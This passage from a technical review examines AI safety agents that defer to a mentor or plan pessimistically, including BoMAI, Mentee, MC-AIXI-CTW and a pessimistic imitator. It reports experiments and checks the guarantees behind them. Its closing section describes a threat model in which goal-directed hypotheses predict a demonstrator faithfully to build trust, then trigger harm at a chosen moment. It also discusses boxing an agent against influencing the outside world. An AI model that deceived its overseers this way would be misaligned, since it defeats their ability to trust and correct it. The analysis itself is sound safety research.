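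| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These are good results for one general-purpose agent. In Kuhn poker, for instance, the best possible average per round against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent also matched or beat two earlier general agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every small problem where the team could run them. Tiger and Extended Tiger needed by far the most simulations, but the simpler planner scored far worse than ρUCT only in Extended Tiger. Veness and colleagues think that, on their modest test set, multi-step planning mattered less than learning an accurate model.

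Pacman, which has about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, was much harder. The agent moved through a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts. It could detect only adjacent walls, food and ghosts in its direct line of sight, and a rough signal of nearby food. It looked four steps ahead with 500 simulations per move, and its score rose with both experience and search effort. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

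The agent learned all this by making mistakes. In Tiger, it took a random action at step t with probability 0.99 × 0.9999ᵗ, and two of its three actions open a door. It would therefore open the tiger's door about 3,000 times in 25,000 steps through random exploration alone. These mistakes don't matter in a game that restarts, but where one such mistake is permanent, the agent would need another source of experience, such as a mentor.

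### What the theorems cover

The prediction theorem applies when the next observation and reward depend only on a fixed number of recent steps, by a rule that never changes. If the context trees are deep enough to cover those steps, the total expected squared error grows at most logarithmically with time, so the average per step goes to zero. A similar theorem shows that, for any fixed policy, the average squared difference between its value under the context-tree mixture and its true value also goes to zero.

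Neither theorem guarantees good actions. Veness and colleagues also assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning roughly that the agent can recover from any mistake, and argue that the agent's long-run average reward then approaches the best possible. They concede that the argument isn't completely rigorous, because their theorem is for a countable class of models but each KT estimator averages over a continuum of coin biases.

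For a fixed horizon, the value estimates of the planner, ρUCT, are also guaranteed to converge to those of an exhaustive search as the number of simulations goes to infinity. The experiments used horizons of 2 to 12 steps and a few hundred to 25,000 simulations, so the guarantee gives little information about how close the planner's estimates came to those values.

The ergodicity assumption is the main problem for safety, because it rules out the traps that pessimism is meant to avoid. The bounded tree depth also limits capability, and Veness and colleagues expect the agent to do poorly wherever a short tree can't predict well. They consider it unrealistic to use the agent on real images or audio.

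### Successors

Veness and colleagues point out that the agent's trees could branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, not just on recent bits, and the same method of averaging would still work. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) is part of a broader effort to give the agent a richer description of its history than the raw bits.

In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), a human gives the agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, new knowledge while it runs, and the agent uses this knowledge to build new candidate models. The paper proves that the agent's value converges relative to the best available sequence of models, and tests the agent on problems that include controlling epidemics on large contact networks. The human contributes hypotheses but doesn't choose actions, so they are not a mentor in Cohen and Hutter's sense. A pessimistic agent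 could still use this kind of help, since a human could add a dangerous possibility that its original model class lacked.

An arXiv search limited to 2025 and 2026 found one new context-tree agent, AIQI-CTW, from *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Its context trees predict the agent's own future return after each possible action, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It has no world-model and does no planning. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI-CTW did better for the same computing time, mostly because it decides much faster. But the comparison allowed little computation, and MC-AIXI-CTW ran only 40 simulations per decision in the grid. Kim and Lee note that it can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation.

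AIQI-CTW is a less promising basis for a pessimistic agent because it has no set of possible worlds over which to take a worst case. It also never stops exploring, and in these experiments it made at least 1% of its decisions at random throughout.

### What pessimism would require

To make MC-AIXI-CTW pessimistic, a designer would replace its average over trees with a worst case over the most probable ones. The first difficulty is that context-tree weighting returns only the average, which it computes quickly by never listing the individual trees.

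Listing the retained trees is easy in the depth-2 example, where β = 0.9 keeps four of the five. But for D = 5, before the agent has any data, β = 0.95 keeps 2,269 trees and β = 0.99 keeps more than 27,000. Data concentrates the weight on fewer trees, but only for contexts the agent has visited. In unvisited contexts, where pessimism is supposed to help, there is no data to distinguish one way of branching from another. The experiments used depths of 32 to 96, and each complete world-model has a separate tree for every bit, which further multiplies the number of possibilities.

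Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian context trees*, give an algorithm that recovers part of the list. It finds the k most probable trees and their exact posterior weights, in time linear in the depth and the length of the data. They designed it for sequences without actions, but it should be possible to adapt it. A program could then add up the weights and stop exactly when they exceed β, because context-tree weighting computes the sum needed for this exactly, whereas Cohen and Hutter's Algorithm 1 can only bound it. In a simple implementation on binary data, the running time grows with k², so Kontoyiannis and colleagues consider the method practical only for fairly small k.

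Even a complete list of trees would not make the agent pessimistic enough. If the agent has never tried an action in the current context, a tree that branches on that action has no data at the relevant leaf, so it gives each bit of the reward a 50% chance of being 1. When rewards are written as ordinary binary numbers, the expected reward is then about half the maximum. A tree that doesn't branch on the action predicts its result from the results of other actions. The lowest expected reward over all the trees could therefore be fairly high, even though the agent has no data on the action in that context.

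This happens because each leaf already averages over all possible coin biases. A properly pessimistic agent would have to treat each bias as a separate hypothesis, including one that makes reward almost impossible. Veness and colleagues suggest using a fine grid of biases to make the class countable for their optimality argument, and the same grid could be used here. But with just ten possible biases per leaf, one tree with 16 leaves becomes 10¹⁶ hypotheses.

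Respect for precedent also requires a world-model in which reward stops permanently once some event E happens. A tree of depth D can't represent "E has happened at some point" unless the last D bits contain a sign of it. In Pacman, one step takes 26 bits, so a depth of 96 covers fewer than four steps. Suppose opening two valves causes a disaster, and the agent opens them a hundred steps apart. When it opens the second valve, a tree of that depth can't represent that the first is already open.

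After E has happened, the tree can detect that reward has stopped by branching on whether the last reward was zero, because Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are never zero. Recognising E when it happens is harder. The tree could branch on whether E has happened, but the designers would then have to describe E in advance, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. A smaller problem is that the KT estimator never gives a probability of exactly zero. The pessimistic value is therefore never exactly zero either, so the rule that sends the agent to its mentor at Y = 0 would never apply. The designers would need to replace the zero in that rule with a small positive threshold, or use leaves with fixed probabilities.

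The planner would have to change as well. ρUCT estimates averages, and a separate search in each plausible tree would find the best policy for that tree, not the policy with the best worst case. Sampling error also matters, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to fall below the true minimum. If ten models give a policy a true value of 0.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about 0.42 on average. The agent would be more pessimistic than its models justify, by an amount that depends on how many simulations it ran.

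The mentor is much easier to add. The query rule needs a world-model drawn at random from the posterior, and drawing a tree takes little computation. At each node, the program stops with a probability equal to the first term's share of the mixed probability, and otherwise branches. At the root of the depth-2 example, this share is 14%, which is the posterior weight of the tree that ignores context. Context trees can also model a policy. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained one to predict the planner's choices and used it in place of random rollouts, which significantly improved play in the cheese maze. A designer could train one on a mentor's actions in the same way. The resulting agent could ask for help when the mentor seemed likely to do better, but without planning for the worst case, it would have no guarantee of respecting precedent.

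No one seems to have published a pessimistic or mentor-querying agent built on context trees. Two arXiv searches returned Cohen and Hutter's paper and the context-tree papers, but nothing that combined them. The searches didn't cover forums or the wider web, where someone may have described an informal attempt.

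## Gridworld agents that compute information gain

The pessimistic agent asks for help when its mentor might earn much more reward than the agent can count on by itself. Two related agents, BoMAI and Mentee, ask when they expect to learn a lot from watching the mentor. Neither plans for the worst case. BoMAI has not been implemented, but researchers have run Mentee in a small gridworld, along with several agents that explore without a mentor.

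### BoMAI's query rule

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent in a sealed room with a human operator who enters its rewards. The agent works in fixed-length episodes and maximises only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent should have nothing to gain by influencing the outside world.

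Before each episode, the agent decides at random whether a human mentor will choose all the actions in it. The probability of asking is

p = min{ 1, η × IG }

where η is a positive constant and IG is the *expected information gain*, which measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change if the mentor takes over:

IG = E[ Σ w(ν, π | after) × log( w(ν, π | after) / w(ν, π | before) ) ]

The sum is over all pairs of a world-model ν and a mentor-model π. The expectation is over every way the episode might go, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

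Suppose an episode is one step long, and the agent knows that the mentor will press a button. Two world-models have equal weight, and one predicts a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3.

| Result | Probability | New weights | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.6 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.19 bits |
| No reward | 0.4 | 0.125 and 0.875 | 0.46 bits |

The expected information gain is 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.30 bits, so with η = 1 the agent asks 30% of the time. Once the weights reach 0.99 and 0.01, another press would yield only 0.015 bits on average.

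The information gain also includes what the agent learns about the mentor. Suppose the weights are equal again, and the mentor either always presses the button or never does, with equal probability. Watching the mentor reveals which, giving one bit, and half the time it also gives the 0.30 bits about the world. The expected total is 1.15 bits, so the agent is certain to ask, mostly to find out what the mentor does.

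The rule does not account for the stakes. If the agent already knows the mentor's policy and its two world-models have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it has only 0.08 bits left to learn. With η = 1, it therefore asks the mentor at most 8% of the time, even if the unlikely model predicts a catastrophe. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.995 would keep that model in its plausible set and plan for the catastrophe.

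BoMAI has guarantees of mentor-level performance and vanishing queries. Besides realizability, these require a prior with finite entropy, meaning that the agent has only a finite amount to learn. A mentored episode yields IG bits on average and happens with probability p, which is proportional to IG until it reaches 1. The information that the agent expects to gain is therefore at least proportional to p², and the total can't exceed what it lacked at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most

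η × (entropy of the prior) / (prior weight of the true world-model × prior weight of the true mentor-model)

The bound is finite but very loose. With 1,000 equally likely world-models, 1,000 equally likely mentor-models and η = 1, it is about 20 million. Since p² is never more than 1, the bound doesn't restrict p in the first 20 million episodes.

### Mentee's query rule

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, adapt the rule to Mentee, an agent that has no episodes. Without episodes, the agent needs some other way to decide how much mentoring to consider. If an informative lever is ten steps away, one mentored step may teach the agent nothing. Mentee therefore considers every duration m:

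p = Σ over m ≥ 1 and k from 0 to m − 1 of [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] × min{ 1, (η / m) × V(m, k) }

V(m, k) is the information the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. These older estimates keep the probability of mentoring up long enough that m mentored steps can happen in a row.

Each duration m has m values of k, so its total weight is 1/(m(m + 1)). One-step mentoring has half the weight, and all durations of ten steps or more together have a tenth. If mentoring for fewer than ten steps is uninformative, Mentee asks with probability at most 0.1, whatever the value of η. It also decides again at every step, so it can't commit to ten mentored steps in a row. This scheme is enough for an asymptotic proof, but a practical version might do better by asking the mentor to act for a whole block of steps, as BoMAI does.

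When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under the average of all its world-models, whereas BoMAI plans with only the most probable one. Mentee has the same two guarantees as BoMAI, as long as rewards in the distant future count for little. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that only its exploration is safe. Mentee could still cause a disaster when acting for itself if it has generalised badly from its experience.

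They also calculate the information gain for slot machines with unknown payout probabilities, which shows why the finite-entropy condition matters. With a uniform prior, the first pull of a machine yields 0.28 bits on average. After ten pulls with five wins, another pull yields 0.058 bits, and after 100 pulls with 50 wins, 0.007 bits. The gain per pull is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pulls so far. The total gain has no limit, because no finite number of pulls determines the payout probability exactly. Suppose an agent with BoMAI's rule, one-step episodes and η = 1 can learn about a machine only from its mentor's pulls. It would query its mentor about 1,200 times in the first million steps. The probability of a query would still go to zero, but the total number of queries would keep growing as the square root of time.

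### What BoMAI leaves to be approximated

Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable". Realizability requires a world-model that simulates everything relevant to the agent's observations and a mentor-model that matches a real person. The world-models are Turing machines, and if one stalls, BoMAI assumes blank observations and zero reward from then on. Detecting a stall is as hard for BoMAI as it is for the universal mixture.

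Computing the information gain exactly is as impractical as exhaustive planning, since the agent would have to evaluate every possible episode under every pair of models, but parts of the computation should be easy to approximate. The information gain is an average, so a program can estimate it from simulated episodes. It also splits into a part about the world and a part about the mentor, so an agent with 1,000 models of each kind needs 2,000 weight updates per simulated episode instead of a million. Planning uses only the most probable world-model, but the agent still has to find it.

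BoMAI's safety theorem adds an assumption about memory. The agent might believe that its reward depends on something it can influence outside the room, such as someone tampering with the computer after the operator leaves. To discourage such beliefs, the prior reduces a world-model's weight for each bit of memory the model uses during an episode. The theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model with such a belief uses more memory than the true one. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), an earlier version of the work, counted only the space on the machine's tape. The later version also counts the machine's internal states, which can store information too.

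Both papers include a small test of the looser claim that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten environments from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control problems. For each, they took the neural-network agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard and picked the one whose widest hidden layer was smallest. They used the width of that layer as a proxy for memory and the number of dimensions in the environment's state as a proxy for its size.

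Network width tended to grow with the number of state dimensions, from 8 units for a pendulum with 3 dimensions to 400 and 1,600 for two versions of a walking robot with 24. The rank correlation across the ten environments is about 0.9. But the harder version of the robot used a network four times as wide for the same state size, so difficulty may matter as much as size. Several of the networks also come from methods that learn which actions to take without predicting observations. The test therefore gives little evidence about how much memory accurate world-models need. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the question, and suggest comparing an environment with a strictly larger one that contains it.

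### AIXIjs: model classes and planning

AIXIjs is a JavaScript program that runs AIXI-like agents in small gridworlds. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) describes the software, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) reports experiments with it. These agents have no mentor, so the experiments test model classes, planning and exploration, but not deference.

In the standard set-up, the agent moves around a 10 × 10 maze that contains one reward dispenser. It can move in four directions or stay still, and it observes only which of the four adjacent tiles are walls. Walking over an empty tile gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. The dispenser looks like an empty tile but gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent plans with ρUCT, using 600 simulations with a horizon of six steps, and results are averages over 50 runs.

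The team compared two model classes. In the first, the agent knows the maze and is unsure only where the dispenser is, which gives 100 world-models. Listing every possible maze would be infeasible, since even a 6 × 6 grid with two types of tile has about 70 billion layouts. The second class instead gives each tile its own probability distribution over its contents (a *Dirichlet* model). This lets the agent be unsure about the walls, the number of dispensers and their rewards, while each update still takes constant time.

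The Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward under its whole mixture, did significantly better with the Dirichlet class, even though it started with less information. It had more to learn and so explored more of the maze, although with either class it had mostly stopped exploring by about step 150. Its rewards also varied more with the Dirichlet class, because it sometimes left a dispenser to look for a better one. With the list of 100 locations, the agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser, so it stayed there.

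A pessimistic agent would have trouble with either class. The list makes it easy to find the plausible set, but with equal weights, β = 0.95 keeps 96 of the 100 locations. A six-step plan can reach at most seven tiles, including the starting tile, so every plan finds nothing in at least one plausible model. Without a mentor to show it the dispenser, the agent would have no reason to search. The Dirichlet class, like context-tree weighting, provides no list of models over which to take a worst case.

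The short planning horizon also affected the results. These runs used a discount factor of 0.99, at which the first six steps account for only 6% of the value of a constant stream of rewards. Looking further ahead takes more computation, since worst-case planning time is proportional to the product of the horizon and the numbers of simulations, models and actions. For the list of 100 locations, this product is already 1.8 million per decision.

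### Comparing ways to explore

Aslanides and colleagues also compared the Bayesian agent with agents that explore or plan differently, some of which share a component with mentor-querying agents.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Result | Related component |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL knowledge-seeker | Maximises expected information gain | Explored the most, by a wide margin with the Dirichlet class | BoMAI's and Mentee's measure of learning |
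| Square and Shannon knowledge-seekers | Seek improbable observations | Stayed at the dispenser when using the list of locations | None, but surprise is an alternative measure |
| Thompson sampling | Draws one model at random and follows its best policy for a while | Earned less than the Bayesian agent, with high variance | The random draws in the pessimistic query rule |
| Minimum description length | Follows the best policy for the simplest model not yet refuted | Beat the Bayesian agent in a deterministic maze | BoMAI's planning with a single model |

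The knowledge-seekers ignore reward. The Square and Shannon versions stay at the dispenser because its random payouts remain hard to predict. A fair coin would have the same effect because each flip carries one bit of surprise, even though the information gain is zero if all the agent's models agree that the coin is fair. A query rule based on surprise could therefore keep calling the mentor forever because of random noise, while BoMAI's rule would not. In one run with the Dirichlet class, the KL knowledge-seeker came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

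Thompson sampling did badly partly because of the planner. When the agent drew a model that placed the dispenser more than six steps away, it couldn't plan far enough ahead to act usefully. The gap narrowed when each agent had a ten-step horizon and 100 milliseconds per decision, because planning with one model is faster than planning with a mixture. The pessimistic query rule could have a similar problem. If the mentor would need 20 steps to reach a reward, an agent that plans six steps ahead would give the mentor's policy a low value and might not ask for help.

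The minimum-description-length agent's success depended on the order of its models. The models were all equally complex, so the team ranked them by location, beginning near the agent's starting position. The agent therefore checked nearby tiles first, while the Bayesian agent often went deeper into the maze without searching those tiles thoroughly. BoMAI would also plan with one model at a time, so its performance could depend just as much on its prior.

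### The inquisitive agent and Mentee among traps

An agent can also use Mentee's kind of query rule to decide when to explore on its own. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), which does this. Inq's rule has the same form as Mentee's, but V is the information about the environment that the agent expects to gain by following a knowledge-seeking policy. With a bounded horizon, Inq is *strongly asymptotically optimal*, which means that in every computable environment, its value approaches, with probability 1, that of the best policy available from its current position.

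A runnable version can't fully keep this guarantee, because Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even if they are limited to deterministic ones. Cohen and colleagues compared Inq in gridworlds with agents guaranteed only that their average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero. The grid was 10 × 10, with dispensers at least five moves from the start, and the planner used 600 simulations and a six-step horizon. These runs test information gain as a guide to exploration, but they don't test when an agent should defer to a mentor, because Inq has none.

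Strong asymptotic optimality is dangerous where mistakes are permanent. The 2020 paper that introduced Mentee proves that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes any given event, including its own destruction, unless the event becomes inaccessible. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. For any action the agent has tried only finitely often, there is a computable world in which one more try brings maximal reward from then on. An agent that must do well in every computable world can't ignore that possibility, so it keeps trying everything.

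In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in AIXIjs, this time with a mentor. They added traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap and a 20% chance of containing a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor had the traps' locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee used a Dirichlet class for the world, 1,200 simulations per decision and η = 0.1.

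Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, which explores in bursts whenever the expected information gain exceeds a declining threshold. Those three agents had no mentor and explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on 6.7% of steps, with a reported spread of 2.5 percentage points. Its probability of deferring fell slowly, and it was also slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away. The Dirichlet class may partly explain the slow decline, because there is always a little more to learn about its probabilities, as with the slot machines.

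The experiment shows that a weak mentor can be enough, but its setup made the problem easier in two ways. First, the program treated each tile separately, so it could handle all 15¹⁰⁰ of Mentee's mentor-models. Each model assigned every tile one of 15 sets of directions, from which the mentor picks at random. Second, the real mentor seems to have behaved in exactly this way, so realizability held for the mentor by design.

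The traps were also common and harmful enough that avoiding them didn't require pessimism. Mentee's prior gave an unknown tile equal chances of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A trap subtracts 30 reward per step and a dispenser adds 0.75 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward has good reason to stay off unknown tiles. If the prior had made traps less than a fortieth as likely as dispensers, expected reward would have favoured stepping onto unknown tiles. A pessimistic agent with a trap in its plausible set would still have refused, but the experiment didn't include rare traps.

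## An imitator with half a million demonstrator models

The pessimistic agent, MC-AIXI-CTW and Mentee all plan, so they need models of how the world responds to their actions. An agent that just copies a demonstrator needs only hypotheses about which action the demonstrator would pick next, so it can do without world models, rewards and planning. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues apply pessimism to these hypotheses and run the resulting imitator on a toy problem simple enough for exact Bayesian updating.

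An imitator aims only to match its demonstrator. In an appendix comparing the two approaches, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic planner should do modestly better than a human mentor. For instance, if the evidence supports some pattern in the world with 99.5% confidence, a planner with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit it, whether or not the mentor does.

### Acting on the lowest probability

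At each step the imitator updates its posterior over demonstrator-models and keeps those that pass the α test. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the leftover probability.

Suppose the action is a single bit, True or False, and two models are plausible. One gives True a probability of 1/3 and the other gives it 2/3. The lowest probability is then 1/3 for both True and False, so the imitator answers True a third of the time, answers False a third of the time, and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time. If a third plausible model gives True a probability of 1, the lowest probability for False drops to zero and the imitator asks two-thirds of the time.

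An imitator that averaged the first two models with equal weights would answer True half the time and never ask. The pessimistic imitator asks because the models assign different probabilities, not because the answer is random. If every plausible model gave True and False a probability of 1/2 each, the lowest probabilities would also be 1/2 each, and the imitator would pick an answer at random without asking.

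Finding the lowest probability for each action could be slow when there are many possible actions. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a shortcut for a fixed list of k models. Its algorithm draws a candidate output from the models' plain average, then decides whether to accept it. In the most cautious setting short of always abstaining, the probability of acceptance is the candidate's lowest probability under any of the models divided by its average probability. In the two-model example, the algorithm draws True half the time and accepts it with probability 2/3, so it outputs True with probability 1/3, as before. A single round reproduces the imitator's rule exactly, with abstaining in place of asking, and evaluates the models on only one candidate.

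### The theorems

All the guarantees assume realizability, but only for the demonstrator's policy, since the imitator has no world-models. The demonstrator need not be deterministic.

The safety guarantees depend on the true model staying in the plausible set. To show that it probably will, the proof uses the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. Take the two models above with equal weights, and suppose the 2/3 model is true. If the demonstrator says True, the true model's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if she says False, it falls to 1/3. The inverse weight therefore goes from 2 to either 1.5 or 3, and its average is (2/3) × 1.5 + (1/3) × 3 = 2, the same as before. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. So the chance that the true model's weight ever falls from its prior value, w, to α is at most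 α/w. As long as the weight stays above α, the model always passes the test and remains in the plausible set.

The bound on querying concerns θ, the probability of asking at a given step:

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ S, where S = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum runs over the imitator's whole life. The total squared disagreement among plausible models is finite over the steps where the imitator receives an answer. It receives one only with probability θ, which adds the third factor that makes the cube. Even when the sum of cubes is finite, the imitator may make infinitely many queries. The expected number in the first t steps is at most t^(2/3) × S^(1/3), so the bound on the share of steps that need a query shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(1/3).

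When the true model is in the plausible set, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's probability, d. The imitator queries with probability θ and the demonstrator then chooses, which adds θ × d. The total is at most (1 + θ) × d. In the one-bit case, if the demonstrator says False a third of the time and θ is also 1/3, False comes up with probability 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, which is exactly 4/3 of the demonstrator's rate.

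These factors multiply over time. The demonstrator would say False ten times in a row about once in 59,000 attempts. If the plausible set stayed the same throughout, the figure with the imitator in charge would be about once in 3,300. Cohen and colleagues combine this reasoning with the limit on querying to bound the probability of any event in the first t steps. If the event has probability p when the demonstrator always acts, then the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays plausible is at most

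t²S / [ log( t²S / 27p ) − 3 log log( 1 + (t²S/p)^(1/3) / 3 ) ]³

The probability of losing the true model, at most α/w, has to be added to this. The theorem also requires the environment and the demonstrator to be *fair*, meaning they respond to actions, not to who chose them. A client who gets angry after learning that a program wrote an email would violate this assumption.

The bound shrinks as p does, but only like the inverse cube of a logarithm. The result is much stronger for events that the demonstrator would never cause. The imitator also gives these events zero probability as long as the true model is plausible, so the total risk is at most α/w. Losses can also be unlimited, whereas earlier imitation learning theory assumed a cap on how bad a mistake could be.

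### The travel agency

In the experiment, the demonstrator works for a travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client needs a restaurant, she sends a colleague four True-or-False answers about whether it should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a photogenic setting. She picks each answer at random, and the probability of True is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on the client and the feature. Three possible probabilities for each of the 12 client-feature pairs give 3¹² = 531,441 demonstrator-models, one of which is correct.

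Each client wants recommendations with the same probabilities as the demonstrator's. A client leaves if the recommendations it has received to date are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities as under the demonstrator's. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after a single False.

At each step, client 1 asks for a recommendation with probability 1/4, and clients 2 and 3 with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise no client asks, and every model predicts that the demonstrator does nothing. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with 20 random seeds. It made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client ever left. At these frequencies, clients make about 12,300 requests per run, so about 4% of the recommendations needed a query.

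One figure in the paper draws every step of a single run as a pixel, black for a query and green for an unassisted step. A table gives the posterior for the same run at step 1,000, which is enough to reconstruct what the imitator was doing. For client 2, nearly all the weight is on the probabilities 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1. Suppose this client asks for a restaurant, and consider the answer False, True, False, True:

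| Model of client 2's four features | Weight relative to the best model | Probability of this answer | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1, 1/3, 1 | 1 | 0.222 | yes |
| 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1 | 2⁻¹⁸ | 0.444 | yes |
| 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1 | 2⁻²² | 0.111 | yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 2⁻²⁶ | 0.148 | yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 2⁻⁴⁸ | 0.074 | no |

An α of 10⁻¹⁴ is about 2⁻⁴⁶·⁵, so the last model just misses the cutoff. The lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to this answer is 0.111, so the imitator gives it half as often as its best model would. The model that assigns this probability is about four million times less likely than the best one.

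Any answer with False for the second or fourth feature gets probability zero, because the best model rules it out. The lowest probabilities of the other four answers add up to 10/27, so at step 1,000 the imitator still asks the demonstrator on 63% of client 2's requests. The same calculation gives 44% for client 1, who has made more requests, and 86% for client 3.

The table doesn't fit the stated frequency for client 3, though. The demonstrator has always answered True on this client's fourth feature, and each such answer puts the 2/3 model another 0.585 bits behind the model that always predicts True. The gap is 10.53 bits, which corresponds to 18 answers. A client who asks on 1/16 of steps should have made about 62 requests by then, and the imitator would have queried on most of them. A frequency of 1/64 would fit much better, and may be what the program used. In that case each run had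 only about 10,750 requests, and 4.5% of them needed a query.

### Where the 487 queries come from

α almost entirely determines the query count. Suppose a feature's true probability of True is 2/3 and the last remaining rival value is 1/3. Each True answer doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each False halves them. Since True comes up twice as often, the odds gain one net doubling for every three answers on average. Pushing the rival below the cutoff takes 47 net doublings, or about 141 answers. The imitator keeps asking about a client until it has settled the slowest of the four features, which takes perhaps 160 queries, so three clients need about 480.

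So in this problem the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, but the theorem allows far more. If all the models start with equal weight, which is consistent with the posterior in the table, then S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the bound on querying would allow a query at every step for about the first 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. The bound on unlikely events is also very loose. Over 32,768 steps, it falls below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

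With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the chance that the true model ever stops being plausible is at most about five in a billion. The same bound applies to the chance that the imitator gives a False to a client who always wants a Michelin star. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but here it is eight orders of magnitude below. With α = 10⁻⁹, the true model would still stay plausible with probability above 99.9%, and the imitator would probably need about a third fewer queries. The paper reports results only for α = 10⁻¹⁴.

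### How hard the test was

The run shows that the algorithm works as designed when its assumptions hold, and that it can need far fewer queries than its theorems allow. Handling half a million models was less demanding than it sounds because the features are independent. The posterior splits into 12 separate questions with three options each, so a program can store it as 36 numbers. Each query answers four of these questions and changes the weights of hundreds of thousands of models.

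Cohen and colleagues did not compare the imitator with any other method, and a much simpler one might have done as well. The demonstrator could handle each client's first 100 requests, after which a program would copy the best-fitting model. This would take 300 queries, and the program would pick the right values for all 12 features more than 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues also cite earlier imitators that would have been natural comparisons. These ask for help when an ensemble disagrees or when they predict a large error.

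The clients' behaviour was a reasonable check for serious mistakes. If the imitator had settled on 1/3 for a feature where the client wanted 2/3, the client would typically have left after about 20 recommendations. It was a weaker check for rare failures, because even with no losses among 60 clients (three in each of 20 runs), the chance of losing a given client could still be as high as 5%. Even the demonstrator has at least a 1 in 128 chance, for each feature with a true probability of 1/3 or 2/3, of eventually driving the client away with her own random answers.

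The experiment also didn't test the paper's main advance, which is to cover environments that never restart, where one mistake can lead the imitator into situations that the demonstrator would never have reached. In the travel agency, each new request was random and did not depend on earlier recommendations, and the demonstrator considered only which client was asking. A mistake could lose a client but couldn't lead to an unfamiliar kind of request.

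Realizability held by construction, but without it the imitator can settle on a wrong probability. Suppose the demonstrator answers True exactly half the time for some feature. The models with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 then fit equally well in the long run, and the odds between them drift at random. After about 2,200 answers on average, one of them falls below the cutoff. The imitator then stops asking about that feature and uses a wrong probability permanently. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible for real demonstrators. They think it plausible that if the closest model in the class rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they have no theorem for this.

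### Model classes that are harder to learn

The travel agency's models are easy to tell apart, but those in other classes could be much harder to distinguish. Cohen announced the paper in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), which discusses the concern that some hypotheses might themselves be goal-directed agents. Such a hypothesis could predict the demonstrator perfectly for a long time to build up posterior weight, then predict something harmful at a well-chosen moment.

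Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied with a hard case in which there are N equally likely models and N important decisions, and on each decision one model's prediction differs from all the others. That model is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the true model and all the others predict the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which situation it is in, so it has to query every time, and most answers eliminate only one model. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a real person was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make the number of queries impractically large.

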